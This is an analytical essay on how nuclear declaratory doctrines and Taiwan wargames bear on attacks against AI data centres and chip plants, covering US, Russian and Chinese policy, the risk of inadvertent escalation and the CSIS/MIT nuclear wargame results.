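A nuclear-armed state's declaratory policy is its public account of when it might use nuclear weapons. A government thinking of bombing a rival's AI training site can check this policy to see whether the attack would meet an announced condition for nuclear use. It cannot look up how much nuclear risk the rival would accept to defend the site, or what the rival would do after an attack. Governments write declaratory policies for enemies and allies to read, while their armed forces plan from separate, secret guidance.

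None of the doctrines described below lists data centres, chip plants or AI among the things nuclear weapons protect, so whether an attack on them could bring a nuclear response has to be inferred from the doctrines' general wording. When the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which contains the text they agreed, does not mention computing or any condition for nuclear use.

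### The United States

In 2010 the Obama administration limited nuclear use to "extreme circumstances". The first Trump administration kept that phrase in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, but added that it could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, regards the added explanation as unprecedented. Among these attacks the Pentagon listed those on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States, its allies or its partners, and those on nuclear forces, their command and control, or the systems that detect an incoming attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* took this to cover a debilitating cyber attack or serious damage to the power grid.

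"Infrastructure" is broad enough to cover a data centre, a chip plant or the power station that supplies them. But the attack must also be "significant" and "strategic", and those two sentences don't define either word. Extreme circumstances also only "could" include such an attack, so even if one clearly qualifies, a president may consider a nuclear response but hasn't promised one.

The Biden administration dropped the 2018 review's list. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) says that the "fundamental role" of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack, but that they also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that this wording differs from the 2018 wording but still covers non-nuclear attacks.

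Biden's officials had considered two stricter policies: no first use, and a "sole purpose" declaration, under which nuclear weapons would exist only to deter or respond to nuclear attack. They rejected both because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do "strategic-level damage", and because some allies were particularly vulnerable to them. The Pentagon gave no examples, but an East Asian ally whose economy depends on a handful of chip plants would fit that description.

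Whether a state might respond with nuclear weapons also depends on who attacks it. In its 2022 policy, the United States promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and comply with it. If such a state wrecked an American data centre, this promise would rule out a nuclear response, however bad the damage. In 2018 the Pentagon made the same promise but reserved the right to adjust it.

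It is slightly unclear whether the 2018 or the 2022 nuclear posture review now describes American policy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* reported that in March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he planned no formal posture review and thought the declaratory policy of the first Trump term "very good". The Pentagon is instead conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review", according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* found that the 2026 National Defense Strategy contains little detail on nuclear policy. In August, Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, confirmed that declaratory policy would not change. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview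 U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* points out that the 2018 and 2022 reviews agree on the main point, which is that the United States might use nuclear weapons first, in extreme circumstances, after a non-nuclear strategic attack on itself or its allies and partners.

The new review could change a president's options once he decides that an attack qualifies for a nuclear response. Correll told Breaking Defense (2026) and other outlets that the aim was to offer more options for "any conceivable escalation scenario". Defense Daily's *Pentagon Nuclear Review Draws Scrutiny Over Expanded Options* describes concern that this could mean a larger role for low-yield weapons in regional wars. Correll says he wants to make adversaries less willing to use nuclear weapons in such a war. Both effects are possible, because a president with a small nuclear option can more credibly threaten to answer a non-nuclear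 attack with it, and may also find the threat easier to carry out.

### Russia

Vladimir Putin approved Russia's current doctrine in November 2024, as Ukraine tested one of his red lines by firing American-made missiles into the Bryansk region, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. The official English text, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible. The two simple ones are reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies, and the use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against them. The other three matter more for AI infrastructure.

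In its 2020 nuclear doctrine, Russia reserved the right to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons if the attack threatened "the very existence of the state". The 2024 version requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus (Arms Control Association, *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*). Losing a border province might meet the new test but not the old one. A missile strike on a data centre takes no territory, so Russia would have to call it a critical threat to sovereignty. It might do so if it believed its future independence depended on AI, but nothing in the doctrine suggests that the drafters had this in mind.

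The second condition is new, and it depends on the weapons used rather than the target. Russia may consider nuclear use if it has reliable data that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons have taken off in a "massive" launch and crossed its border. A large enough drone raid on a Russian data centre would therefore meet this condition before it hit anything. The doctrine gives no number for "massive".

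The third condition, already present in 2020, covers enemy "actions" against critically important state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. It specifies no type of weapon, so a cyber attack could qualify, but the clause on critical threats to sovereignty requires conventional weapons. A cyber attack that ruined a purely commercial Russian data centre would therefore meet none of the five conditions.

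Russia's list of military risks, which is separate from the five conditions, includes attacks on environmentally hazardous facilities that could cause technological, ecological or social disasters. A nuclear power station that supplies a data centre might count as such a facility, though the data centre itself hardly would. TASS's *NATO, Ukraine creating threats to nuclear security, NPT* summarises a November 2026 article in which Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, went further. He argued that massed non-nuclear attacks capable of causing such disasters could justify a pre-emptive nuclear strike, but conceded that the doctrine does not directly provide for pre-emptive use. Under the doctrine, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

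The doctrine also expands the range of states that Russia may hold responsible for an attack. If a non-nuclear state attacks with the participation or support of a nuclear one, Russia treats it as a joint attack by both. Russia might therefore also blame a nuclear-armed state that supplied the missiles or targeting data for a non-nuclear state's strike on a Russian data centre.

Foreign analysts mostly think Moscow published the new text to frighten NATO. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine, Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons* calls it part of a strategy to intimidate Ukraine's Western partners. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish research institute PISM, agrees and adds that the lower declared threshold did not make nuclear use in the current war more likely. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, interprets the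 text more sympathetically. In its view, an adversary certain of devastating retaliation should not take rash steps because it mistakenly believes Russia is about to use nuclear weapons.

### China

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will not be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. The government repeated this in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. Read literally, the promise rules out a nuclear response to any cyber or conventional attack on AI infrastructure, however much damage it does.

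Analysts debate whether China would keep its promise not to use nuclear weapons first if its nuclear forces came under non-nuclear attack. If American missiles were destroying Chinese launchers and command posts, Chinese leaders might have to use their nuclear weapons or risk losing them. The Pentagon judges in its annual reports on China's military that China's strategy probably includes considering a nuclear strike in that case, or after a non-nuclear attack with effects close to those of a nuclear one. A 2004 Chinese military textbook, *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, discussed lowering the nuclear threshold if an enemy threatened non-nuclear strikes on nuclear power stations, large dams or major cities. Scholars disagree about whether this meant first use or only stronger threats.

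American officials have tended to judge China's nuclear policy by the forces it is building. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) acknowledged that China's declared policy had not changed, but objected that its secrecy about new forces raised questions about its intentions. Four years later, officials expected a larger arsenal to give China the option of limited nuclear first use. A state with that option can still keep a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but its rivals will plan for the possibility that it won't.

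### The other nuclear-armed states

North Korea has the broadest conditions for nuclear use. A September 2022 law allows it if the country's leaders judge that a fatal attack on the state's important strategic objects has begun or is imminent, but does not define those objects. The law also provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system for the nuclear forces.

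Pakistan publishes no full doctrine. In an interview published in 2002, General Khalid Kidwai, who then ran the organisation in charge of its arsenal, told Italian researchers that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its forces, strangled its economy or destabilised it politically. The third of these conditions is the nearest any of these states comes to an explicitly economic one. But strangling an economy suggests a naval blockade or the loss of river water, and losing one data centre would be far less serious. India said in 2003 that it would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack or a major biological or chemical one.

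France says its nuclear weapons protect its "vital interests", which it deliberately does not define. President Jacques Chirac suggested in 2006 that these might include the defence of allies and strategic supplies, and such supplies could in principle include advanced chips. Britain would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of its NATO allies. In 2021 it added that it might review its promise not to threaten non-nuclear states with nuclear weapons if emerging technologies posed a danger comparable to weapons of mass destruction. This caveat concerns new means of attacking Britain, so it applies more to an attack carried out by AI than to one on a British data centre. Israel does not acknowledge its nuclear arsenal and has no declared doctrine.

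### Four targets

The table applies the American, Russian and Chinese texts to a non-nuclear attack by a nuclear-armed rival. "Possible" means the wording allows for a nuclear response, not that one is likely.

| Target | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial training site | Possible if the effects are "strategic" | Possible after a massed air attack or a "critical threat"; not after a cyber attack alone | Excluded |
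| Site that also runs military work | Possible on the same test | As above, unless nuclear forces depend on it | Excluded |
| Site or cable serving nuclear command and control | Listed in 2018 | Possible by any means of attack, if the loss would disrupt a nuclear response | Excluded on paper; the most doubtful case |
| Chip plant on an ally's territory | Possible; allies and partners are covered | Possible for Belarus; for other allies, only if ballistic missiles are used | Excluded |

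An attack on a commercial training site is a weak case for a nuclear response under the American wording, because a company can lose a very expensive building while the country carries on much as before. It is hard to say whether lost time in AI development counts as strategic damage. Washington might decide that it does if it believed a six-month delay would let a rival reach superintelligence first. But that harm would still lie in the future, whereas destroying any of the examples in the 2018 list does immediate harm.

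If a data centre does military work, the victim loses more in an attack and has a stronger claim that the attack was strategic. But armies expect to lose military targets in a war, and an attack on one looks less outrageous than an attack on a civilian company. The 2018 list also doesn't mention ordinary military installations. Nuclear threats therefore don't obviously protect a data centre used to plan supply convoys better than one used to train chatbots.

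The clearest case in both the American and the Russian texts is a site or cable that carries nuclear command and control. It is also where inadvertent escalation is most likely, because only the victim can be sure which data centres carry such traffic, and neither doctrine names them. (The overlap can arise when armed forces rent commercial computing.)

Whether a stated nuclear policy could cover an attack on a chip plant depends on whose ally is attacked. American policy covers "partners" as well as treaty allies, so it could include Taiwan, with which the United States has had no defence treaty since 1980. However, the policy does not specify that an attack on Taiwan's chip plants would qualify. Russia's clause on conventional attacks that pose a critical threat covers only one ally, Belarus.

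### What happens when someone crosses a line

The Soviet Union promised in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first. East German military documents that came to light after the Cold War showed Warsaw Pact plans for early nuclear use, and Russia dropped the promise in 1993. China's promise is much older and fits better with how it has built and kept its forces for most of that time, but no outsider can verify it. The table's last column therefore records what China says, which is some evidence of what it would do but not a guarantee.

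Promises to consider nuclear use also do not reliably predict what a state will do. According to Medvedev, Ukraine and Western countries have already created situations that "formally" meet Russia's conditions. He does not list them, but Ukraine hit an early-warning radar in 2024 and strategic bombers in 2025, and both attacks fit the clause on infrastructure needed for a nuclear response. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, which Medvedev explains by saying that the president weighs the harm done against the response and has so far seen no immediate need. In the same article he claims that in some situations the president is "obligated" to use them. The doctrine better supports his statement that the president weighs the response, since it only reserves a right to use nuclear weapons.

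An older threat covered economic infrastructure. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Americans would demand "the strongest possible response" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, backed terrorism against the coalition or destroyed Kuwait's oil installations. Iraq set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, and the United States did not use nuclear weapons. Bush later wrote, with his national security adviser, that he had ruled out nuclear retaliation even for a chemical attack. Iraq did not use its chemical weapons against the coalition, which may have been partly because of the vague threat.

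These cases are good evidence that meeting a stated condition does not automatically lead to nuclear use, but weaker evidence that the threats fail to deter, because there is no incident to record when everyone heeds them. NATO governments sent Ukraine weapons that Moscow had warned them not to send, but they did not send their armies to fight.

Governments often leave it deliberately vague which attacks they would answer with nuclear weapons. American officials wrote in 2022 that their nuclear posture should "complicate an adversary's entire decision calculus", and Russia's doctrine lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use as one of its principles. If the United States declared that it would defend certain named laboratories with nuclear weapons, a rival might conclude that it could safely bomb the others. Rehman's suggestion to name some laboratories as off limits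 has this problem, though he did not say that they should be protected with nuclear weapons.

A vague threat can also deter an attacker that thinks it is very unlikely to be carried out. By Ellsberg's critical-risk formula, an attacker that would gain 10 by destroying a training site and lose 1,000 in a nuclear response should hold back if it puts the chance of that response above about 1%.

One objection is that a leader who has hinted at nuclear use may feel obliged to follow through if the hint fails to deter an attack, to protect the credibility of later threats. The American political scientist Scott Sagan called this the commitment trap in a 2000 article of that name. A leader can back down more easily from a vague threat than from an explicit one, but domestic opponents can still ask why he did nothing.

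The other objection is that vague thresholds encourage attackers to test them with small attacks. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the threat is genuine, meaning that the victim would certainly answer the destruction of its main training site with nuclear weapons. The attacker also thinks that a victim whose threat is genuine would answer each smaller attack with nuclear weapons 20% of the time. Each unanswered attack lowers the attacker's estimate that the threat is genuine, from 10% at the start to 1.2% after ten attacks. After eleven, the estimate is just below 1%, and the attacker goes ahead with the strike on the main training site.

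The weak point in this reasoning is the 20% figure. If a victim whose threat is genuine would never use nuclear weapons over a small attack, the attacker learns nothing from its restraint, and the attacker's estimate should still be 10% after the eleventh probe. Medvedev's explanation of Russian restraint, if true, describes a government that tolerates lesser harms because they are lesser. An attacker who had watched a rival tolerate years of intrusions into its AI companies could easily conclude, wrongly, that the rival's nuclear threat was a bluff.

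## War over Taiwan: chip plants, shared command systems and the nuclear wargames

A war over Taiwan could wreck the world's most important chip plants and put nuclear forces at risk, even if neither side tried to attack computing infrastructure. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but deliberately leaves open whether it would defend the island. If the United States did fight, it and China would attack each other's missile units, satellites and command posts, some of which also serve nuclear forces.

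The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) owns most of the important chip plants and makes chips to other firms' designs, including Nvidia's AI processors. A 2024 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at 69% in 2022 and projected 47% for 2032. The figure usually quoted, 92%, is out of date. It comes from a 2021 study by the same two bodies and describes capacity in 2019 for logic chips made on processes below 10 nanometres. The share has probably fallen since 2022, because TSMC's first advanced plant in Arizona began mass production at the end of 2024. Taiwan's share of AI processors is very likely still well above half. In late 2025 Nvidia's Arizona-made chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one working unit.

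### The plants as shield and as target

Taiwanese leaders have long hoped that the chip industry protects the island. The journalist Craig Addison called it a "silicon shield" in a 2001 book, and President Tsai Ing-wen used the phrase in 2021. In theory, China would hesitate to start a war that cut off its own supply of chips, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend Taiwan. Neither claim can be confirmed from history. China has not invaded since TSMC was founded in 1987, but it also didn't invade in the nearly four decades before that. American export controls have weakened this deterrent, because since 2022 they have restricted which AI chips Chinese firms can buy, including chips that TSMC makes, so China now has less to lose from a war.

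Others see the plants as a reason to attack. In 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist at a government-linked research centre in Beijing, said that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the same year that nobody could control the company by force, because its plants depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. If he is right, an invader who captured the buildings, and perhaps some of the staff, could make very few new chips.

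Destroying the plants would be easier than running them. If China can't buy the best AI chips and expects its rival to benefit from them for years, it has some reason to disable the plants, even without taking the island. That motive is an inference. Beijing's stated reasons for wanting Taiwan concern national unity and are much older than the chip industry.

In *Broken Nest*, the American academics McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed the best-known plan for using the plants as a threat. They argued that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. They wanted to deter an invasion by making the island "unwantable", without threatening a great-power war. Taiwan would promise to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, perhaps through an automatic mechanism, and its allies would prepare to take in the engineers. Sweden made a similar threat about its iron-ore mines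 to deter Nazi Germany.

The plan has the same credibility problem as Schelling's threat to tip over a rowing boat. Taiwan would be ruining its most valuable industry just when it most needed money and friends, and Beijing may doubt that it would. An automatic mechanism would reduce the doubt, but a false alarm might set it off. Taiwanese officials have rejected the plan. In 2022 the head of the National Security Bureau, Chen Ming-tong, said there was no need to blow up plants that couldn't run without foreign parts. The next year the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the armed forces would not tolerate anyone else blowing them up. The threat has also weakened since 2021. McKinney and Harris cited an estimate that China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020, but Chinese firms have since learnt to make much better ones.

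McKinney and Harris admit that no single punishment on their list would be enough, and that their strategy depends on the United States doing nothing that China's leaders would regard as an act of war. But the list includes Taiwanese missiles aimed at mainland chip plants, including one in Shanghai, and possible American consent to nuclear weapons for Japan, South Korea and Australia. Elbridge Colby departed further from that condition before he became the Pentagon's policy chief. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan*, he thought it imperative to destroy TSMC if China tried to capture its plants, and did not want to leave this to Taiwan. American forces would then be bombing a partner's factories on territory that China calls its own. Unless the United States was already at war with China, in which case the bombing would add little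 to the fighting, this could bring it into the war.

Losing the plants would make computing elsewhere more valuable, whoever destroyed them. The owner of a training site could no longer easily replace its chips, and so might accept more risk to protect the site.

### How conventional fighting could lead to nuclear use

Both governments would probably want to keep a war over Taiwan conventional. The political scientist Barry Posen explained how they might fail in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), a study of a possible war between NATO and the Soviet Union. His argument can be set out in five steps:

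1. One side attacks the other's conventional forces for ordinary military reasons.
2. Some of the targets also serve the nuclear forces, or are close to them, so the attack weakens both.
3. The victim can see the damage but not the motive, and in the middle of a war it is likely to assume the worst.
4. Its leaders begin to fear that they will soon be unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack.
5. They get nuclear weapons ready, give commanders more freedom to fire them, or use a few while they can. The attacker may mistake even the preparations for a coming nuclear strike.

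Posen worried about NATO's plans for the air war in central Europe and for the northern seas. To fly safely over Eastern Europe, NATO aircraft would first have attacked Soviet air defences, including radars that also gave warning of nuclear bombers. In the north, American submarines hunting Soviet attack submarines might also have sunk Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Some American planners wanted that result. Mark Cancian recalls in *Confronting Armageddon* (2024) that the US Navy's Maritime Strategy of the 1980s called for attacks on Soviet missile submarines to change Moscow's view of the nuclear balance and encourage it to end the war.

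*Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), by James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, focuses on command and control. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear missiles, but they can also help defend against conventional ones, so an enemy has a reason to attack them in a conventional war. Acton describes three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear use. The victim may think that the attacker is preparing a nuclear strike. It may fear that its own nuclear forces will not survive. Or it may be confident that it can retaliate, but escalate before it loses the sensors it would need to limit the damage in a nuclear war.

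Mark Cancian writes that American officials have warned China that attacking these satellites would cross a red line. Chinese strategists reply that the satellites are legitimate targets because they can also guide attacks on conventional forces.

Caitlin Talmadge applied Posen's argument to China in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017). She judged that an American conventional campaign would weaken China's ability to retaliate without removing it. For example, American forces hunting conventional DF-26 missiles could destroy nuclear ones, because the DF-26 can carry either type of warhead. But Talmadge was more worried about what Chinese leaders would believe. After strikes on the mainland, they might suspect that Washington had wider aims. Damage to their radars and communications would make it hard to tell how much of their arsenal was left. They could then see limited nuclear use as their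 least bad choice, despite China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel studied Chinese military writings and interviewed Chinese strategists for *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019). They found that Chinese strategists were confident China could keep a conventional war from becoming nuclear, but doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war once it began. American experts tended to worry more about a conventional war becoming nuclear and less about controlling a nuclear war. Each side's confidence could be dangerous. Chinese commanders who expect a war to stay conventional have less reason to look for signs that it won't. American commanders might fire a few nuclear weapons believing the exchange would stay small, but China might see no point in holding back.

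### Data centres, weapons sites and shared power

These scholars were writing about radars, submarines, satellites and missiles. Posen's argument would apply to a data centre only if its computers supported the victim's nuclear forces, the attacker struck the centre for some other reason, and the victim concluded that its ability to retaliate was in danger. The public evidence establishes only parts of this, mostly for the United States.

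American armed forces use commercial computing. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, for work at every level of secrecy. In 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An enemy would therefore have ordinary military reasons to attack some commercial data centres. The announcements of these deals did not mention nuclear command and control.

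The US government has also offered AI companies land at sites connected with nuclear weapons. In July 2025 the Department of Energy, which is responsible for making American warheads, chose four of its sites for AI data centres and new power stations: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Savannah River supplies tritium for warheads, and Oak Ridge includes the Y-12 plant, which makes their uranium parts. Paducah is a closed gaseous diffusion plant, the kind of target Kahn placed on rung 28 of his ladder. The department's earlier list of 16 candidates included Pantex in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. In October 2025 the Air Force offered land for data centres on five bases, none of which has nuclear missiles or operational nuclear bombers.

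The risk from these locations is inferred. Weapons plants make warheads or their parts but do not control them. If an enemy destroyed a data centre at Savannah River, every American missile could still be fired, so American leaders would have no reason to fear they were being disarmed. They might still see the strike as an attack on the nuclear arsenal. The site covers about 800 square kilometres, and an attacker who aimed only at the data centre would be relying on American leaders to notice how far it was from the weapons work. A release of radioactive material would make it much harder for them to distinguish a strike on the data centre from one on the weapons work.

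Shared power supplies and cables could cause a more serious mistake, because they may connect a data centre to distant forces. In 2008 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that critical missions at American bases depended almost entirely on the civilian power grid. Important sites have backup generators, but an attacker who cut the power to a group of data centres could also black out a base, and damage to an undersea cable could interrupt military as well as commercial traffic.

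There is no public evidence that either country sends nuclear orders or missile warnings through a commercial AI data centre. The most dangerous scenario, in which a strike on a training site leaves a nuclear command unable to detect an attack, is therefore hypothetical. It would become more plausible if armed forces used large AI models to process warning data. Less is publicly known about China's systems than about American ones. China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages its armed forces to use civilian technology, so American planners have reason to suspect that large Chinese data centres support the military, but they cannot tell from the policy which ones matter to the nuclear forces.

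### Fifteen wargames of one invasion

CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested some of these arguments in a series of wargames in 2024. Cancian and Heginbotham report in *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* that the US Department of Defense paid for the research. The team simulated the same Chinese invasion, set in 2028, fifteen times, with 85 participants from government, the armed forces, universities and research institutes. Separate groups of players commanded American, Chinese and Japanese forces, and the American group also controlled Taiwan's. Each turn covered three and a half days. The organisers used probability tables to decide the results of battles.

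The players were military commanders, so they could only recommend nuclear use to their political leaders. The organisers played those leaders and approved every request because they wanted to see what nuclear use led to, but they didn't tell the players this beforehand. Mark Cancian warns that the results don't show how likely nuclear use would be in a real war, because political leaders might well refuse. The organisers varied how far American forces could strike the Chinese mainland with conventional weapons, and whether China had low-yield nuclear weapons.

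Players used nuclear weapons to destroy targets in eight of the fifteen games. In two others, a China team only set off a weapon high in the atmosphere, where the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics without killing people directly. A China team made the first destructive use in seven of the eight games, each time because it thought its invasion was failing. Its troops typically landed, but by weeks three to five it had lost too many ships to supply them. Many players feared that a humiliating defeat would threaten Communist Party rule, and they gambled on nuclear weapons to avoid it. The attacks usually targeted Taiwanese ground forces but killed far more civilians than soldiers. The researchers estimated that they would kill between 80,000 and 350,000 civilians on Taiwan.

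In the eighth game, the United States used nuclear weapons first. The United States and Japan typically lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships in the first week, and that game's American team wrongly concluded that it was losing the war. It fired more than a thousand nuclear warheads at China's nuclear forces and related targets. Enough Chinese missiles survived to cause several million American casualties, and the United States accepted a Chinese enclave on Taiwan.

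| How the game ended | No destructive nuclear use | Destructive nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire and Chinese withdrawal | 5 | 0 |
| Ceasefire with a Chinese enclave on Taiwan | 1 | 4 |
| Chinese forces on Taiwan destroyed, no Taiwanese independence | 0 | 1 |
| Nuclear war against cities | 0 | 3 |
| No settlement | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 8 |

(The two games with only a high-altitude explosion are in the middle column.)

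A China team used nuclear weapons first in seven games. This gained China an enclave in three of them and led to a nuclear war against cities in three others. In the seventh, American forces responded with ten tactical nuclear weapons against the Chinese troops on Taiwan. China accepted defeat there in return for an American promise not to recognise Taiwanese independence.

The five withdrawals depended on terms that China could present as something other than defeat. Its troops could go home, and Taiwan would return the prisoners it held. The CSIS and MIT team recommends preparing such offers before a war, because there would be little time during the fighting to agree on them with Taiwan and Japan. In the games, American attacks on Chinese cities, or on military targets inside them, always led to further attacks on cities.

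American nuclear superiority did not deter the China teams. The United States had about 1,550 warheads in the game to China's 840, but the China teams that used nuclear weapons accepted the risk of devastation whatever the exact number. Matthew Cancian (2025), in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, uses this result to argue against building more warheads. The result supports Sechser and Fuhrmann's side of the dispute over superiority, but only weakly, because experts playing a game do not face real destruction. Low-yield weapons made little difference. Including the high-altitude explosions, China teams were the first to use nuclear weapons five times without low-yield weapons and four times with them.

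American promises to defend Japan seem to have had more effect. Most China teams treated a nuclear attack on Japan as equivalent to one on the United States, and only one team made such an attack. The teams considered Taiwanese troops a safer target, which is a bad sign for the chip plants because Taiwan has no formal American guarantee.

In the published account, chip plants and data centres played no part in how the games worked, what the players decided or what the team concluded. The games therefore can't show whether losing those facilities would have changed anyone's decision. Players turned to nuclear weapons because the war was going badly, without any dispute about computing. A real invasion could easily ruin TSMC's plants as a side effect, because the main ones are near cities on Taiwan's west coast, which faces China.

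The games also covered only an invasion. The same researchers later ran games on a blockade, presented in CSIS's *Report Launch*. Mark Cancian thinks nuclear use is less likely in a blockade than in an invasion. But a long blockade could be almost as bad for chip production, since Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel.

Other exercises have been smaller, and some began after more escalation had taken place. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, ran two in 2023. The China team used a nuclear weapon in the one set in 2030 but not in the one set in 2027, when China's arsenal was less developed. CNAS's *Over the Brink* (2024) used two more to study nuclear coercion in a long war. The scenario in the Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* begins after American strikes have hit Chinese missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads,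 China has dropped its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and American forces have moved to their second-highest state of alert. Much of the escalation that Posen and Talmadge were trying to explain is therefore assumed from the start.

### The case that entanglement is overstated

The fifteen games included several of the accidents that worry Posen and Acton. American forces sank Chinese missile submarines while hunting attack submarines. They destroyed nuclear warheads during strikes on conventional missile units and hit command posts that served both nuclear and conventional forces. In one game they deliberately attacked China's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. According to Mark Cancian, no China team seriously considered nuclear retaliation for any of this, because they always decided that enough of their arsenal had survived. American teams didn't consider it either when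 China destroyed early-warning satellites.

In two games, the China teams used nuclear weapons when the invasion began to fail, even though the rules barred American forces from attacking the mainland or China's missile submarines. The CSIS and MIT team concluded that American war plans should accept more risk in striking the mainland.

The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang reached a similar view of entanglement by studying the forces themselves. In *Assessing China–U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (winter 2021–22), he judged the risk of inadvertent escalation extremely low. He expected enough of China's nuclear forces to survive accidental conventional attacks, and its leaders to keep at least emergency communications with them. China's highly centralised command would also make an unauthorised launch unlikely. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukraine attacked a Russian warning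 radar and strategic bombers. This offers some support for Wu's view, although Russia had less to fear than China would because its arsenal is much larger.

These are good reasons to think that a single damaged radar or command post would not start a nuclear war. The games are weaker evidence about Talmadge's argument, because they removed much of the confusion it depends on. The China teams could see their missiles and warheads on a board, coloured to show which were ready to fire, whereas a real Chinese leader might be trying to count them after losing contact with several bases. The games are also a poor test of Acton's misread warning, because each turn covered three and a half days and a government may have to judge such a warning in minutes.

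The players were also not Chinese leaders. About a quarter of the players on the China teams were China experts, and Matthew Cancian writes that members of the American intelligence community played the Chinese side. They may have reacted more or less calmly to damage to China's nuclear forces than Chinese officials would, and nobody outside Beijing can be sure which.

The published account lists six games in which American attacks damaged or disrupted Chinese nuclear or shared systems without causing nuclear retaliation. Six games are too few to rule out even a large risk. If such attacks caused nuclear retaliation 39% of the time, the chance of seeing none in six independent games would still be 0.61⁶, or about 5%.

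Attacks on shared systems may also be more dangerous once someone has used a nuclear weapon. In one game, China set off a high-altitude nuclear explosion over the Pacific, American forces hit its command posts with conventional hypersonic missiles, and China accepted a withdrawal. In another, China used nuclear weapons against American ships, and the United States replied with conventional strikes on its early-warning systems. China issued a 24-hour ultimatum, got no answer and attacked American cities. (The team's summary attributes all three of its worst endings to American attacks on cities, but its record of this game shows that China attacked cities first.) The strikes on the early-warning systems may not have caused China's decision to attack cities. But after their own nuclear attack, China's leaders had much less reason to believe that the Americans were blinding their radars for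 purely conventional purposes.

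## Cyber attacks and nuclear crises in wargames, played by people and by language models

The players in the CSIS and MIT games were already fighting a large war when they considered nuclear weapons. A cyber attack on an AI training site could come in peacetime, and it would lead to war only if the victim responded with force. Governments have very rarely responded to cyber attacks with force. But no government has yet lost a leading AI project to one, so researchers have had to study how leaders would react by putting people, and lately language models, into invented crises.

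### How people respond to a cyber attack

In 2017 the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider reviewed strategic wargames that the US Naval War College had run with American officers and officials between 2011 and 2016. Each game had its own scenario, and no comparison group faced the same crisis without the cyber attack, so she could only look for recurring patterns. She wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that decision-makers were surprisingly reluctant to use cyber weapons, even in a crisis that was turning into armed conflict. They were also slow to retaliate with force when the enemy used cyber weapons on them.

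Companies own much of the infrastructure that an enemy might attack, and in 2017 the college ran a game that included them. According to War on the Rocks, the college used the game to study how serious a cyber attack on American infrastructure has to be before it becomes a national security incident, and what the government should then do. An attack on an AI company would raise the same questions, since the company would probably notice the damage before any government did.

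People might hold back after a cyber attack because it has done little damage, or because they regard it as a different kind of act from bombing. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2020) call this the debate between effects-based and means-based thresholds. The debate matters for AI training sites because a cyber attack on one could do enormous damage by means that governments are used to tolerating.

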